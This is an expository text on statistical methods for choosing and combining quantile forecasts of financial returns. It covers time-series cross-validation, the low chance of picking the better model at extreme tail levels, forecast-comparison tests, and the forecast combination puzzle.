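Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, give the main argument for using ordinary K-fold cross-validation on time series. They prove that it is valid for a purely autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past values, provided that the model's errors are uncorrelated. Such a model turns the series into a table in which each row holds one value and the values before it. If those earlier values account for all the dependence, the errors in different rows are uncorrelated, and the rows can be assigned to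 folds at random. K-fold also performed better than a single test period at the end of the series in their simulations and a real example, probably in part because it scores every observation.

The condition holds when the model contains the true one as a special case, even if it also includes unnecessary lags. When the condition does not hold, cross-validation underestimates the model's true error, according to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022). This is a problem for model selection because random folds understate the losses of the candidates that omit part of the true model.

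Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that even uncorrelated errors are not enough. Write each observation as yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is its predictable part and εᵢ has variance σ². Let mᵢ be the model's estimate of μᵢ with observation i left out. The expected squared error is then

σ² + E[(μᵢ − mᵢ)²] − 2E[mᵢεᵢ].

The middle term measures how good the model is, and σ² is the same for every model. Cross-validation ranks the models correctly on average if the last term is zero, which it is for independent data. In a time series, yᵢ is also a predictor of yᵢ₊₁. The row for yᵢ₊₁ stays in the training set, so εᵢ affects the estimated coefficients, and mᵢ and εᵢ are generally related. The resulting bias differs between models and can change their order. It disappears in large samples, but Lusompa does not estimate its size in small ones.

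Lusompa notes an exception for the last observation in the series, where the term is zero because no later row exists. Rolling-origin validation puts every scored return in that position, which is a good reason to prefer it.

Returns meet these conditions only partly. Daily returns have very little autocorrelation, so the errors of most models are close to uncorrelated. But the errors are far from independent, since large errors follow large errors, and this is the dependence that matters for a tail quantile. The R function for K-fold on autoregressions in Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar* includes a Ljung–Box test, which checks the errors for autocorrelation. A model that omits volatility could pass this test on daily returns even though its exceedances cluster. GARCH and CAViaR are also not pure autoregressions. The proofs by Bergmeir and colleagues and by Lusompa concern squared error, so neither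 shows whether K-fold is valid for the pinball loss.

The bias that Lusompa describes could be more serious for monthly returns. A fall in prices raises the dividend–price ratio, so the surprise in one month's return directly affects the next month's predictor. A monthly sample may also have only about a hundred observations.

### Comparisons of the schemes

Experiments mostly support splitting by time when a series is not stable. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019), Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič compared ways of estimating forecast error on 62 real series and on simulated ones. Blocked cross-validation worked well for stationary series. For non-stationary series, the most accurate estimates came from training on the past and testing on what followed, repeated over several test periods. Returns fall between these cases because their average level is fairly stable but their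 volatility can stay high or low for years.

A forecaster who trains one model on many series, such as the returns of hundreds of stocks, can also validate it on series left out of training. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes how to do this while preserving time order. For a single series, it cites earlier work in which splitting by time gave better estimates of performance than schemes with blocks or gaps.

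For trading strategies, however, *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) reports that Arian and colleagues found combinatorial purged cross-validation better at limiting overfitting than the alternatives, including walk-forward testing. This scheme tests a strategy on many combinations of blocks, which gives many different histories instead of the single history used in walk-forward testing. It also drops training observations whose outcomes overlap with the test blocks. Its drawback is that some of the training data come after the test blocks.

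Cross-validation schemes that keep the data in time order can still give different results. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) applied three such schemes to the same ship's records, and they led to different penalties on model complexity and very different validation scores. It also notes that expanding windows all share the earliest data, so results from successive folds are not independent.

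For daily returns, rolling-origin validation is the safest default. Blocked cross-validation with long gaps is a reasonable alternative when the history is short, the level is far out in the tail and the candidates have few coefficients, because the extra exceedances may matter more than strict time order.

### The winner's loss is too low

Whatever the scheme, the chosen model's validation loss will usually be lower than its future loss. Each estimated loss is partly luck, and choosing the lowest favours models that were lucky. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and their estimated losses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2% of the true loss. The lowest of the ten estimates will on average be 3.1% too low. In the invented table of GARCH, CAViaR and linear quantile regression, selection by level reduced the total loss by less than 2%, and a gain of that size could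 easily be luck.

Selection by level has this problem at every quantile level, and it also makes one comparison meaningless. Add up the lowest loss at each level, and the total can never exceed the total loss of any single model:

Σ_τ minₘ L(m, τ) ≤ minₘ Σ_τ L(m, τ).

This is true of any set of numbers, including pure noise, so if selection by level beats the best single model on the validation data, that is no evidence for or against using it.

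The forecaster should score the chosen models on later returns that played no part in the choice. The simplest way is to select the models on data up to some date and score their forecasts once on a later test period. Nested validation repeats this for several test periods. Before each one, the forecaster reruns the entire procedure on earlier data only, refitting the models, recomputing the validation losses and choosing again at each quantile level. Because the chosen models may change from one test period to the next, the average test loss measures the whole procedure rather than one fixed set of models. The forecaster can fairly compare it with the test loss of one model used throughout or of an equally weighted average of the models' forecasts.

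*Calibration Bets on the Past* trains on 2010 to 2016, validates on 2017 and tests on 2018, then moves these periods forward one year at a time until the test year is 2025. The study chose its models' general settings once, with 2016 as the validation year, and kept them fixed after that. A forecaster choosing a model for each level could use the same calendar, but a single validation year has only two or three expected exceedances at the 1% level. Several rolling origins inside each training period would be a better basis for the choice.

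This protection lasts only if the test data play no part in choosing the models. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* recommends using the test period only once. If a poor result leads the forecaster to add a candidate and try again, the test period has become another validation set. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* cites Bailey and López de Prado's proof that high simulated performance is easy to reach after trying relatively few trading strategies.

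### Choosing how many predictors to use

Cross-validation can also choose a setting within one method. Lee and Shin (2020), in *Complete Subset Averaging for Quantile Regressions*, use leave-one-out cross-validation to choose k, the number of predictors in each regression they average. Given K possible predictors, they fit a quantile regression on every subset of k predictors and average the forecasts with equal weights. With K = 12 and k = 8, there are 495 regressions. When there are too many subsets, they draw a random sample of them, 100 in their simulations. They repeat this for each k from 1 to K and keep the k whose average forecast has the lowest leave-one-out pinball loss at the chosen quantile level.

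Each predictor appears in a fraction k/K of the regressions, so its influence on the average tends to be weaker when k is small. When k equals K, the method is a single regression on all K predictors.

Lee and Shin prove that the choice is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the expected pinball loss with the chosen k, divided by the loss with the best possible k, converges to 1 as the sample grows. The proof allows every regression to be misspecified, but requires the number of predictors to grow no faster than the logarithm of the sample size. It also assumes independent observations, and Lee and Shin leave time series to future work. The guarantee is limited because both losses include the loss that even a perfect forecast would have. If the forecasts from two values of k both approach the true quantile, the ratio converges to 1 whichever one the forecaster picks.

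They nevertheless tried the method on monthly US stock returns from 1950 to 2005, with 12 predictors and training windows of 48 to 180 months. The table shows how much each method reduced the pinball loss relative to the historical quantile over the same window. Bagging averages regressions fitted on resampled data, and Lu and Su's jackknife averaging fits unequal weights by cross-validation.

| Level and window | Complete subsets | Jackknife averaging | Bagging | Average k chosen |
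|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 48 months | −7.1% | −11.7% | +3.1% | 7.4 |
| 5%, 72 months | −0.1% | −2.3% | +2.0% | 8.2 |
| 5%, 120 months | +10.4% | +5.3% | +3.3% | 8.7 |
| 5%, 180 months | +3.9% | +3.3% | −1.1% | 9.6 |
| 50%, 48 months | +10.3% | +7.6% | −1.6% | 9.8 |
| 50%, 72 months | +5.7% | +6.7% | −0.9% | 10.0 |
| 50%, 120 months | +0.3% | +1.3% | −1.1% | 10.5 |
| 50%, 180 months | +3.2% | +3.4% | −1.2% | 10.5 |

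Cross-validation chose smaller subsets at the 5% level than at the median for every window, and larger ones as the window grew. This makes sense because 48 months of data contain only two or three returns below the 5% quantile, too few to estimate many coefficients. The ranking of the three methods also changes between levels. With 48 or 72 months of data, bagging was the best at 5% and the worst at the median. With 120 months or more, complete subsets were best at 5%, and jackknife averaging was narrowly best at the median.

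Equal averaging over subsets can perform poorly when few predictors matter. In simulations where only two did, most subsets contained useless predictors, and the method did worse than jackknife averaging in about half of the samples or more. Meligkotsidou and colleagues have since applied complete subsets of quantile regressions to the equity premium.

### Criteria aimed at one quantile

Behl, Claeskens and Dette developed a focused information criterion for quantile regression, which chooses predictors for a quantity the forecaster specifies, such as tomorrow's 1% quantile given today's predictors. For each candidate set of predictors, the criterion estimates the squared bias and the variance of the resulting estimate of that quantity, and the forecaster chooses the set with the lowest sum. Leaving out volatility as a predictor causes little bias on an average day but a lot on a volatile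 one, so the choice can change with the day's conditions, whereas cross-validation chooses the model with the lowest average loss over all held-out days.

Feldman and Kowal (2023), in *Bayesian Quantile Regression with Subset Selection*, start from a single Bayesian model of the whole distribution. At each quantile level, they then search for small sets of predictors whose linear combination stays close to the model's quantile. They measure closeness by squared error, which is appropriate because the target is the model's quantile, not an observed return. But if the model has the wrong tail, the selected predictors will reproduce that error, whereas pinball loss on held-out returns could reveal it.

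They argue that the usual alternative, LASSO with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, shrinks real effects too much and considers only a narrow range of subsets. They also object to naming one best subset, because many subsets forecast about equally well when predictors are correlated or signals are weak. Instead, they collect all the near-optimal subsets into an "acceptable" family and recommend the smallest subset in it.

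Feldman and Kowal also expect selections to be similar at neighbouring quantile levels, so a forecaster can check each selection against those at nearby levels. If one model wins at 4% and 6% and another at 5%, the result at 5% is probably noise, and using the same model at all three levels would reduce accuracy little, if at all. A model that wins over a wider range of levels can really be better there, as the normal model is at 2.5% and 5% in the t-distribution example.

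## How often cross-validation picks the better model

Cross-validation ranks models by their average loss over a limited number of days, and few of those days carry much information about an extreme quantile. In 1,000 trading days, or about four years, roughly 50 returns fall below a correct 5% forecast and roughly 10 below a correct 1% forecast. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, argues that the effective sample size is the number of these exceedances, not the number of days.

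### Ten exceedances in 1,000 days

Suppose returns are standard normal, so the true 1% quantile is −2.33. One model forecasts it exactly, and another forecasts −2.13, which is 0.2 standard deviations too high. Returns fall below the second forecast on 1.7% of days.

The rival's 1% quantile forecast is 0.2 higher than the other model's. When the return lands above both forecasts, the rival's pinball loss is lower by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, whatever the return was. When the return lands below both, the rival's loss is higher by 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. One day below both forecasts therefore offsets 99 days above both, so the models tie if the return lands below both on 10 days and above both on 990.

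The correct model's advantage comes from returns that land between the two forecasts. About 7 days in 1,000 have such a return, and together they count for as much as 3 full exceedances. But the number of full exceedances varies by about 3 from one sample to another, so a calm period that produces 7 instead of 10 erases the advantage.

### The odds at each level

A similar calculation works at any quantile level τ. If the correct forecast is q and the rival misses by δ, the rival's expected excess loss is, as before, about ½·f(q)·δ², with f the density of returns. Ignoring the few returns that land between the forecasts, the daily loss difference takes one of two values that are δ apart, one with probability τ and the other with probability 1 − τ. Its standard deviation is therefore about δ√(τ(1−τ)). Averaging over n independent days divides this by √n, so the expected t-statistic, the expected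 difference divided by its standard error, is

√n · f(q) · δ / (2√(τ(1−τ))).

If the average difference is roughly normal, the chance that cross-validation picks the better model is the probability that a standard normal variable is below this number. The table gives the results for standard normal returns and δ = 0.2.

| Level | Density f(q) | Expected t, 1,000 days | Better model wins | Days for an expected t of 1.645 | Returns below the correct forecast in that time |
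|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.027 | 0.85 | 80% | 3,800 | 38 |
| 2.5% | 0.058 | 1.18 | 88% | 1,900 | 48 |
| 5% | 0.103 | 1.50 | 93% | 1,200 | 60 |
| 50% | 0.399 | 2.52 | 99% | 430 | 210 |

With an expected t-statistic of 1.645, cross-validation picks the better model 95% of the time. At the 1% quantile level, reaching that expected t-statistic takes about 15 years of daily returns. Even then, a one-sided test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference only half the time.

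The approximation is weakest at the 1% level, where the density changes quickly. An exact calculation there gives an expected t of 0.91 if the rival is too mild and 0.87 if it is too cautious, so cross-validation picks the better model slightly more than 80% of the time.

The last column changes much less across the three tail levels than the number of days does. Coelho proves more generally that as the level becomes more extreme, the number of days needed grows in proportion to 1/τ, while the number of exceedances needed does not grow. For some pairs of forecasts, no test can do better.

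Usually both models' forecasts are wrong. If their errors are δ₁ and δ₂, which have opposite signs when one forecast is too mild and the other too cautious, the δ in the formula becomes |δ₁ + δ₂|. Two models with equal and opposite errors therefore have an expected t of about zero, however far apart their forecasts are.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the loss differences on different days are independent and that the rival's miss is constant, but neither is true of most models of returns. Volatility clusters, so a model that reacts too slowly can be wrong in the same direction for weeks. If this persistence doubles the variance of the average loss difference, the expected t at the 1% level falls from 0.85 to 0.60, cross-validation picks the better model 73% of the time, and the number of days needed doubles to about 7,500.

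Very large differences between forecasts are another problem. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) compared Value-at-Risk forecasts from a rolling window with forecasts from GARCH and estimated a tail index of about 1.5 for the loss differences. A tail index between 1 and 2 means the mean exists but the variance is infinite, so the error in an average over n days shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. With an index of 1.5 and independent days, halving the error takes eight times as many days instead of four.

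### A wrong choice usually costs little

For normally distributed returns, a quantile forecast that misses by 0.2 standard deviations has an expected pinball loss about 2% higher than the correct forecast's, at any quantile level. When cross-validation compares these two forecasts at the 1% level using 1,000 days of returns, it picks the wrong one about 20% of the time, so the average increase in loss is about 0.4%. Larger misses increase the loss more but are easier to detect. The average increase at the 1% level is greatest when the miss is about 0.28 standard deviations, and is still less than 0.5%. At the median, the greatest average increase is about 0.05%.

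A small increase in pinball loss can still matter to a bank, because regulators count exceedances. The rival forecast that is too mild by 0.2 has about 4.2 exceedances in a 250-day year instead of 2.5.

### Choosing many times

Cross-validation picks the correct model less often when there are more candidates. Suppose the correct model is compared with four alternatives, each with an expected t of 0.85, and the loss differences have pairwise correlations of 0.5. Cross-validation then picks the correct model 56% of the time. With nine such alternatives, it does so 41% of the time.

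Selection by level also means choosing a model again at every quantile level. Suppose one model is correct at all four levels in the table and its only rival misses by 0.2 at each. The chance that the rival wins at one or more levels is between 20%, its chance at the 1% level alone, and 39%, the sum of its chances at the four levels. A forecaster could easily end up using different models at different levels when a single model was best at all of them.

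The choice can also flip between neighbouring levels by chance. Suppose two models are equally accurate because one is too mild and the other too cautious by the same amount. If days are independent, cross-validation picks different winners at the 1% and 2.5% levels about 28% of the time, and at the 4% and 5% levels about 15% of the time. The choice can flip just as easily over time. Two 1,000-day validation windows that start a year apart share about three-quarters of their days, but when two models are equally good, cross-validation picks different winners in the two windows 23% of the time.

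A change of winner between quantile levels is therefore weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing when each model wins clearly at one of the levels, as in Hua and Manzan's S&P 500 data, where GJR-GARCH won at 5% and plain GARCH won at 40%.

### When the better model wins in the long run

A selection method is consistent if its probability of picking the better model approaches 1 as the sample grows. Yang (2007), in *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures*, proves that cross-validation with squared error is consistent for independent observations if one model's estimation error stays smaller than the other's by a percentage that does not shrink to zero. The training and validation sets must also both grow, and how large the validation set must be depends on the models.

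The hardest case is choosing between two simple models that are both correct. In Yang's example, one model assumes that the mean is zero and the other estimates it. If the mean is zero, the second model is slightly worse because it estimates the mean unnecessarily. As the sample grows, the probability that cross-validation picks the better model approaches one only if the share of the data used for training shrinks to zero. Yang's algebra implies that averaging over all splits that hold out a tenth of the data picks the worse model about 15% of the time, however long the sample. Holding out half lowers this to 8%.

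Cross-validation does much better when one model improves with more data and the other stays wrong. In Yang's simulations of this case, it picked the better model with little difficulty even when it held out only a tenth of the data. Many models of returns, such as the normal model of t-distributed returns, have errors that more data would not remove. That makes selection easier in the long run, but the next few years of data will still contain too few exceedances.

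Yang also considers voting, which chooses the model that wins the most splits. Voting is consistent under the same conditions if the observations are also identically distributed. For extreme quantiles, though, votes from short test periods would be badly misleading. In the example with a rival forecast of −2.13, about 70% of 21-day months have no return below that forecast, and the rival wins all of those months although it is the worse model. Average loss over the whole period is a safer criterion because it also counts how much each model loses when an exceedance occurs.

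### Oracle inequalities

Other results bound the loss of the chosen model instead of the probability that the choice is right. They compare it with the "oracle", the candidate with the lowest true expected loss, which nobody can identify without knowing the distribution. Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle inequalities for multi-fold cross validation*, prove such a bound for absolute error, which is twice the pinball loss at the median:

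expected excess loss of the chosen model ≤ (1 + 2c) × expected excess loss of the oracle + C·log(1 + K)/(c·n).

Excess loss is loss above that of the true median, K is the number of candidates, and c is any number between 0 and 1. The constant C depends on the size of the forecasts and the distribution of the errors. Because K enters through a logarithm, increasing the candidates from 10 to 100 less than doubles the last term.

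The bound requires independent observations, bounded forecasts and a distribution that behaves smoothly near its median. The validation set must also be at least a fixed fraction of the sample, which rules out leave-one-out cross-validation. *Asymptotics of Cross-Validated Risk Estimation in Estimator Selection and Performance Assessment* (Dudoit and van der Laan, 2003) also excludes it, because the paper's results require validation sets that grow without limit.

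The last term shrinks as fast as 1/n only if the loss differences are not too noisy. *Causal Q-Aggregation for CATE Model Selection* (2023) restates an earlier oracle inequality by van der Laan and Dudoit, which requires that the difference between a candidate's loss and the best possible loss have a variance at most a constant times its mean. In the example with normal returns, the variance is about 0.74 times the mean at the 1% level and 1.25 times at the median, so the condition holds at both. The tail is harder because the loss is much smaller there, which makes an error of a given size about fifteen times larger relative to the loss at the 1% level than at the median.

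Susmann and Chambaz (2023), in *Quantile Super Learning for independent and online settings*, extend the theory to the pinball loss at any quantile level. With n independent observations, the chosen model's expected excess loss is at most the oracle's plus a term of order log(n)/√n. When validation always trains on the past, the extra term is of order log(log t)/√t after t periods. This second result assumes that the same function links the predictors to the quantile in every period, and that the current predictors contain all the useful information about the outcome. Both results require bounded outcomes.

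These bounds are of little use for four years of returns. With n = 1,000, log(n)/√n is about 0.22, while the excess loss in the 1% example is about 0.0005. Unless the unknown constant multiplying log(n)/√n is tiny, the bound allows far worse mistakes than cross-validation is likely to make.

The guarantee also applies only to loss and does not ensure correct coverage. In Susmann and Chambaz's simulations with 1,000 independent observations, their method had the lowest or joint lowest loss at all seven quantile levels, but the intervals between its 10% and 90% forecasts contained 73% of outcomes instead of the intended 80%.

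Even if every candidate is somewhat wrong, the model cross-validation chooses can come close to the oracle, the best of the candidates. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) explains that, for squared error, the two have equivalent excess loss in large samples if the oracle's excess loss shrinks more slowly than log(n)/n. This condition holds when the best candidate has an error that doesn't vanish as the sample grows. The result then guarantees only that the forecaster does about as well as the best of these flawed candidates.

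### Testing the difference at each level

A forecaster can require stronger evidence than a lower average loss before changing models. The usual test is the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average loss difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The standard error usually allows for correlation between loss differences on nearby days. The forecaster runs the test separately at each quantile level and switches models only where the difference is significant.

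The test is unreliable far out in the tail. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, simulated one-day forecasts at the 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% levels under changing volatility. At 1% and 2.5%, the test had little power to reject models that underestimate risk. With up to two years of data, it also sometimes significantly favoured the worse model. Bauer concludes that reliable comparisons at extreme levels need several years of data, over which the market may change.

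Coelho explains why these errors favour the milder forecast. On days without an exceedance, the milder forecast always has the lower loss. If the sample contains no exceedances, the average loss difference favours it, and the estimated standard error reflects only small daily changes in the gap between the forecasts. The t-statistic can then be very large even though the sample contains no information about which forecast is better. In a sample of 250 days, there is an 8% chance that no return falls below a correct 1% forecast. A few exceedances reduce the distortion but do not remove it.

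The same bias appears in real data. Coelho compared six models on seven stock indices in 250-day windows, scoring their forecasts of the 2.5% quantile and expected shortfall together. The ranking on the remaining days contradicted 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less conservative model and 6.9% of those that favoured the more conservative one.

The usual small-sample corrections do not solve this problem, but Coelho found that a bootstrap version of the test largely does. It determines how large the t-statistic must be by resampling the data instead of using the normal distribution. When the variance is infinite, the standard test rejects too often even with 5,000 observations or more, so *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* proposes a test based on subsamples.

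Giving the tail more weight in the score does not help either. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) simulated this with scores for whole distributions, restricted to outcomes beyond a threshold. As the threshold moved further into the tail, the test's correct rejections fell towards zero, and for some scores wrong rejections became more common. The weighted scores used the same few extreme outcomes and discarded the rest of the data.

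### Keeping a set of models

With many candidates, testing every pair will produce some significant results by chance. The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2011, compares all the candidates together. It starts by testing whether all the models have the same expected loss. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the model with the largest excess loss relative to its standard error and tests the remaining ones again. It stops when the test no longer rejects.

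In large samples, the set of surviving models contains the best model with at least the chosen confidence, such as 90%. The set may be small at the median but contain nearly every candidate at the 1% level. A forecaster could use the same model at every level where it survives. But the procedure relies on the same kind of loss differences as the Diebold–Mariano test, and Bauer found similar weaknesses at extreme levels. A model may survive only because there were too few exceedances to remove it.

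### Comparing coverage at several levels together

Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, test several models and quantile levels at once, comparing coverage instead of pinball loss. For each model and level, they estimate the probability that the outcome falls below the forecast, given the predictors used by the models being compared. They then average the differences between this probability and the intended level, usually after squaring them. The constant forecast in the example of calm and stormy days would do badly on this measure, despite its correct exceedance rate.

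One model serves as the benchmark. The null hypothesis is that no rival has a smaller average coverage error at any level. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences in average coverage error, counting only differences that favour a rival, and the critical value comes from a bootstrap. A rejection means some rival beats the benchmark at some level, but doesn't identify which rival or which level.

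Corradi and colleagues simulated samples of 240 observations, using half for fitting and half for testing, and gave the benchmark model the wrong predictor. At the 10% significance level, the test detected the better model about 10% of the time at the 10% quantile level, 27% at the 20% level and 54% at the 30% level. A joint test of all three levels detected it 59% of the time. Most of that power probably came from the 30% level, so the joint result is weak evidence about which model is better at the 10% quantile level.

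Corradi and colleagues forecast the lower quantiles of US economic growth. No rival beat a benchmark based on a financial conditions index in 208 quarters of GDP data, but some did at a one-quarter horizon in 626 months of industrial production data. They attribute the difference to the test's greater power in the larger sample.

Even a clear winner may have poor coverage, because all these comparisons only rank models against each other. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2024) checks a single model's forecasts against outcomes. It uses a quantile regression of the outcome on the forecast, in which the intercept should be zero and the slope one if the forecast is calibrated. The test rejected calibration for GARCH forecasts of S&P 500 returns, taken jointly at the 1%, 2.5% and 5% levels and at horizons from one to ten days. The forecasts understated risk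 in calm periods and overstated it in turbulent ones, and calibration was worse at the more extreme levels. If the winning model shows such errors, the forecaster has a reason to repair it or add another candidate.

### A default model and pooled levels

A simpler safeguard is to choose a default model, such as the one with the lowest total loss over all levels, and replace it at a given level only if another model's loss is lower by some margin, perhaps one standard error of the loss difference. In the 1% example with 1,000 days, this margin lowers the chance of replacing a correct default from 20% to 3%. But if the default is the model that misses by 0.2, the chance of replacing it also falls from 80% to 44%. At the median, the chance of replacing that model is still 94%. The margin keeps the default in place mainly where the data give weak evidence about which model is better, and failing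 to replace the worse model in this example raises the loss by only 2%.

To use more of the data, a forecaster can add up each model's pinball losses at neighbouring levels, say 1%, 2.5% and 5%, and choose one model for all three. If the rival misses by 0.2 at each level, pooling raises the expected t-statistic from 0.85 at the 1% level alone to 1.45, and cross-validation picks the better model 93% of the time instead of 80%. More than half of the expected difference in total loss comes from the 5% level, so the choice at 1% depends mostly on how the models rank at 5%.

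Pooling works if the models rank the same way at all three levels. In the example with t-distributed returns, the ranking reverses between 2.5% and 1%, and a pooled choice would miss this. The loss there is small, about 1% at each level, and four years of returns would rarely be enough to detect it. Pooling is riskier when the levels are far apart or when the forecaster knows that one model's tail has the wrong shape.

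## When an average beats the best single forecast

A forecaster who cannot tell which of two models is better can average their forecasts. If the models' errors partly cancel, the average may be more accurate than both. Bates and Granger (1969) worked out when this happens for two forecasts of the same number, and most later work on combination starts from their formula.

### Bates and Granger's formula

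Bates and Granger scored forecasts by squared error and assumed that both were unbiased, so each one's errors average zero. Elliott compares their method to choosing a portfolio, where two risky assets can be less risky together than either is alone. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the error variances of the two forecasts and ρ the correlation between their errors. With weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second, the combination has error variance

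w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

This is lowest at

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The table applies the formula to forecasts with error variances of 1 and 1.44.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Variance, best weights | Variance, equal weights | Variance, better forecast alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1 |
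| 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, both combinations beat the better forecast, and equal weights do nearly as well as the best weights. With a correlation of 0.9, equal weights do worse than the better forecast alone. The best weights are then 1.29 on the better forecast and −0.29 on the worse one, for a gain of about 2%. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that, if the forecaster rules out negative weights, the better forecast gets all the weight when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 0.83. Equal weights stop beating the better forecast at a lower correlation, 0.65.

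### What the case for combining assumes

The formula shows that combining can help. Whether it usually will depends on several premises, and there is a reasonable objection to each.

An average can beat the best single forecast when the models contain different information. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the main reasons why combining works. Putting all the information into one model can do worse, because estimating the extra coefficients can add more error than the information removes, as in Zhao's regression with all the predictors. One forecast may already contain everything useful in the other, in which case the other should get no weight. But Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Hendry and Clements that a forecast that looked redundant can become the better one after a sudden shift in the series.

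The errors also have to partly cancel. Models of returns are often fitted to the same prices and respond to the same bursts of volatility, so their errors may be highly correlated. A third version of GARCH may then add very little to the first two, and a less accurate but more unusual model may add more. *Non-nested least-squares model averaging* (Bosen Cui and Yang, 2026) gives an exact condition for squared error: some weight on a weaker model helps if the mean squared distance between the two forecasts exceeds the difference between their mean squared errors. In the table, that difference is 0.44. The mean squared distance is 1.24 when the correlation is 0.5, so the weaker forecast helps, and 0.28 when the correlation is 0.9, so it doesn't.

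Combining is also more attractive if the forecaster cannot identify the best model in advance. Timmermann, in *Forecast Combinations*, reports that combinations have often beaten the model that looked best beforehand. But when one model is clearly better, averaging it with poor ones makes the forecast worse. Even if the errors of two forecasts are uncorrelated, their equally weighted average is less accurate than the better forecast when the other's error variance is more than three times as large. For quantiles of returns, the best model is likely to be harder to identify in the tail than at the centre, because cross-validation is more likely to pick the worse model there.

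Finally, the forecaster needs reasonable weights. This condition has proved the hardest to meet, at least for forecasters who try to estimate the weights.

### Why equal weights often beat estimated ones

Equal weights often forecast better than estimates of the best weights, even though the true best weights can never do worse than equal weights. Stock and Watson (2004) called this the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts that they compared many ways of weighting point forecasts, and that the best methods often made little or no use of past performance. In *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model*, the simple average also greatly improved forecasts of the realised volatility of the Dow Jones index, at every horizon and in different periods.

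The usual explanation is estimation error. *Some Statistical Results in the Combination of Forecasts* (1973) already expressed doubt that combining would help much in practice, because the estimated weights were unreliable. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported this explanation with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies.

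With two forecasts, a weight that differs from w* by d raises the error variance by d² times the variance of the difference between the two errors. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, equal weights raise it by 0.039. An estimated weight raises it, on average, by about 1/n times the minimum variance, where n is the number of past forecasts used to estimate it. Here that is 0.87/n, so estimated weights do better than equal weights only with more than about 22 past forecasts. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, equal weights are already the best and estimation can only add noise. The increase in variance from estimation also grows with the number of forecasts. Ten forecasts require nine estimated weights, which add roughly 9/n of the minimum variance, or 15% with 60 monthly observations.

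Claeskens and colleagues ran a million simulations of a similar case, in which each value depended on the previous two values plus noise. One forecast used only the latest value and the other only the value before it. They compared equal weights, an estimate of w*, and inverse-variance weights, which ignore the correlation and weight each forecast by one over its estimated error variance. They estimated the other weights from 30 observations. The table gives the error variances of these combinations for three of their cases, and that of the better single forecast, calculated from their formulas.

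| Coefficients on the last two values | Better forecast alone | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | Estimated best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 and −0.6 | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 and −0.9 | 2.32 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

In the top two rows, having to estimate the best weights adds 3 or 4% to the error, about what the 1/n rule predicts. In the bottom row, the worse forecast has more than twice the error variance of the better one, and equal weights do badly. Estimated weights do much better, but they barely improve on the better forecast alone. Claeskens and colleagues also show that estimated weights can make a combination biased even if the forecasts are unbiased, because the weights and the forecasts usually depend on the same data.

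Inverse-variance weights do well in all three rows, which supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the correlation between errors. In the Bates and Granger example with a correlation of 0.5, these weights are 0.59 and 0.41, and the combined forecast has a variance of 0.88, close to the minimum of 0.87. But with a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 1.11, and dropping the worse forecast would be better. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) found that equal weights did well on average but had no limit on their worst case. Weights based on inverse recent errors cut the worst deterioration from 9.7% to 2.8%, and stayed close to equal except where one forecast was clearly better.

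Restricting the weights is another way to limit the damage. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) compare the usual restrictions in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. Requiring the weights to sum to one keeps the combination unbiased if every forecast is unbiased and the weights are fixed in advance. A second restriction rules out negative weights, which unrestricted methods tend to produce when forecasts are highly correlated. Negative weights require very precise estimates. In the Bates and Granger example, the better forecast gets a weight of 1.05 if the estimated correlation is 0.85, and 1.88 if it is 0.95. Zou and colleagues explain that ruling out negative weights has the same effect as shrinking the estimated variances and covariances. With a true correlation of 0.9, the restriction gives the weights that would be best if the covariance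 were 1.00 instead of 1.08 and the second variance were 1.28 instead of 1.44.

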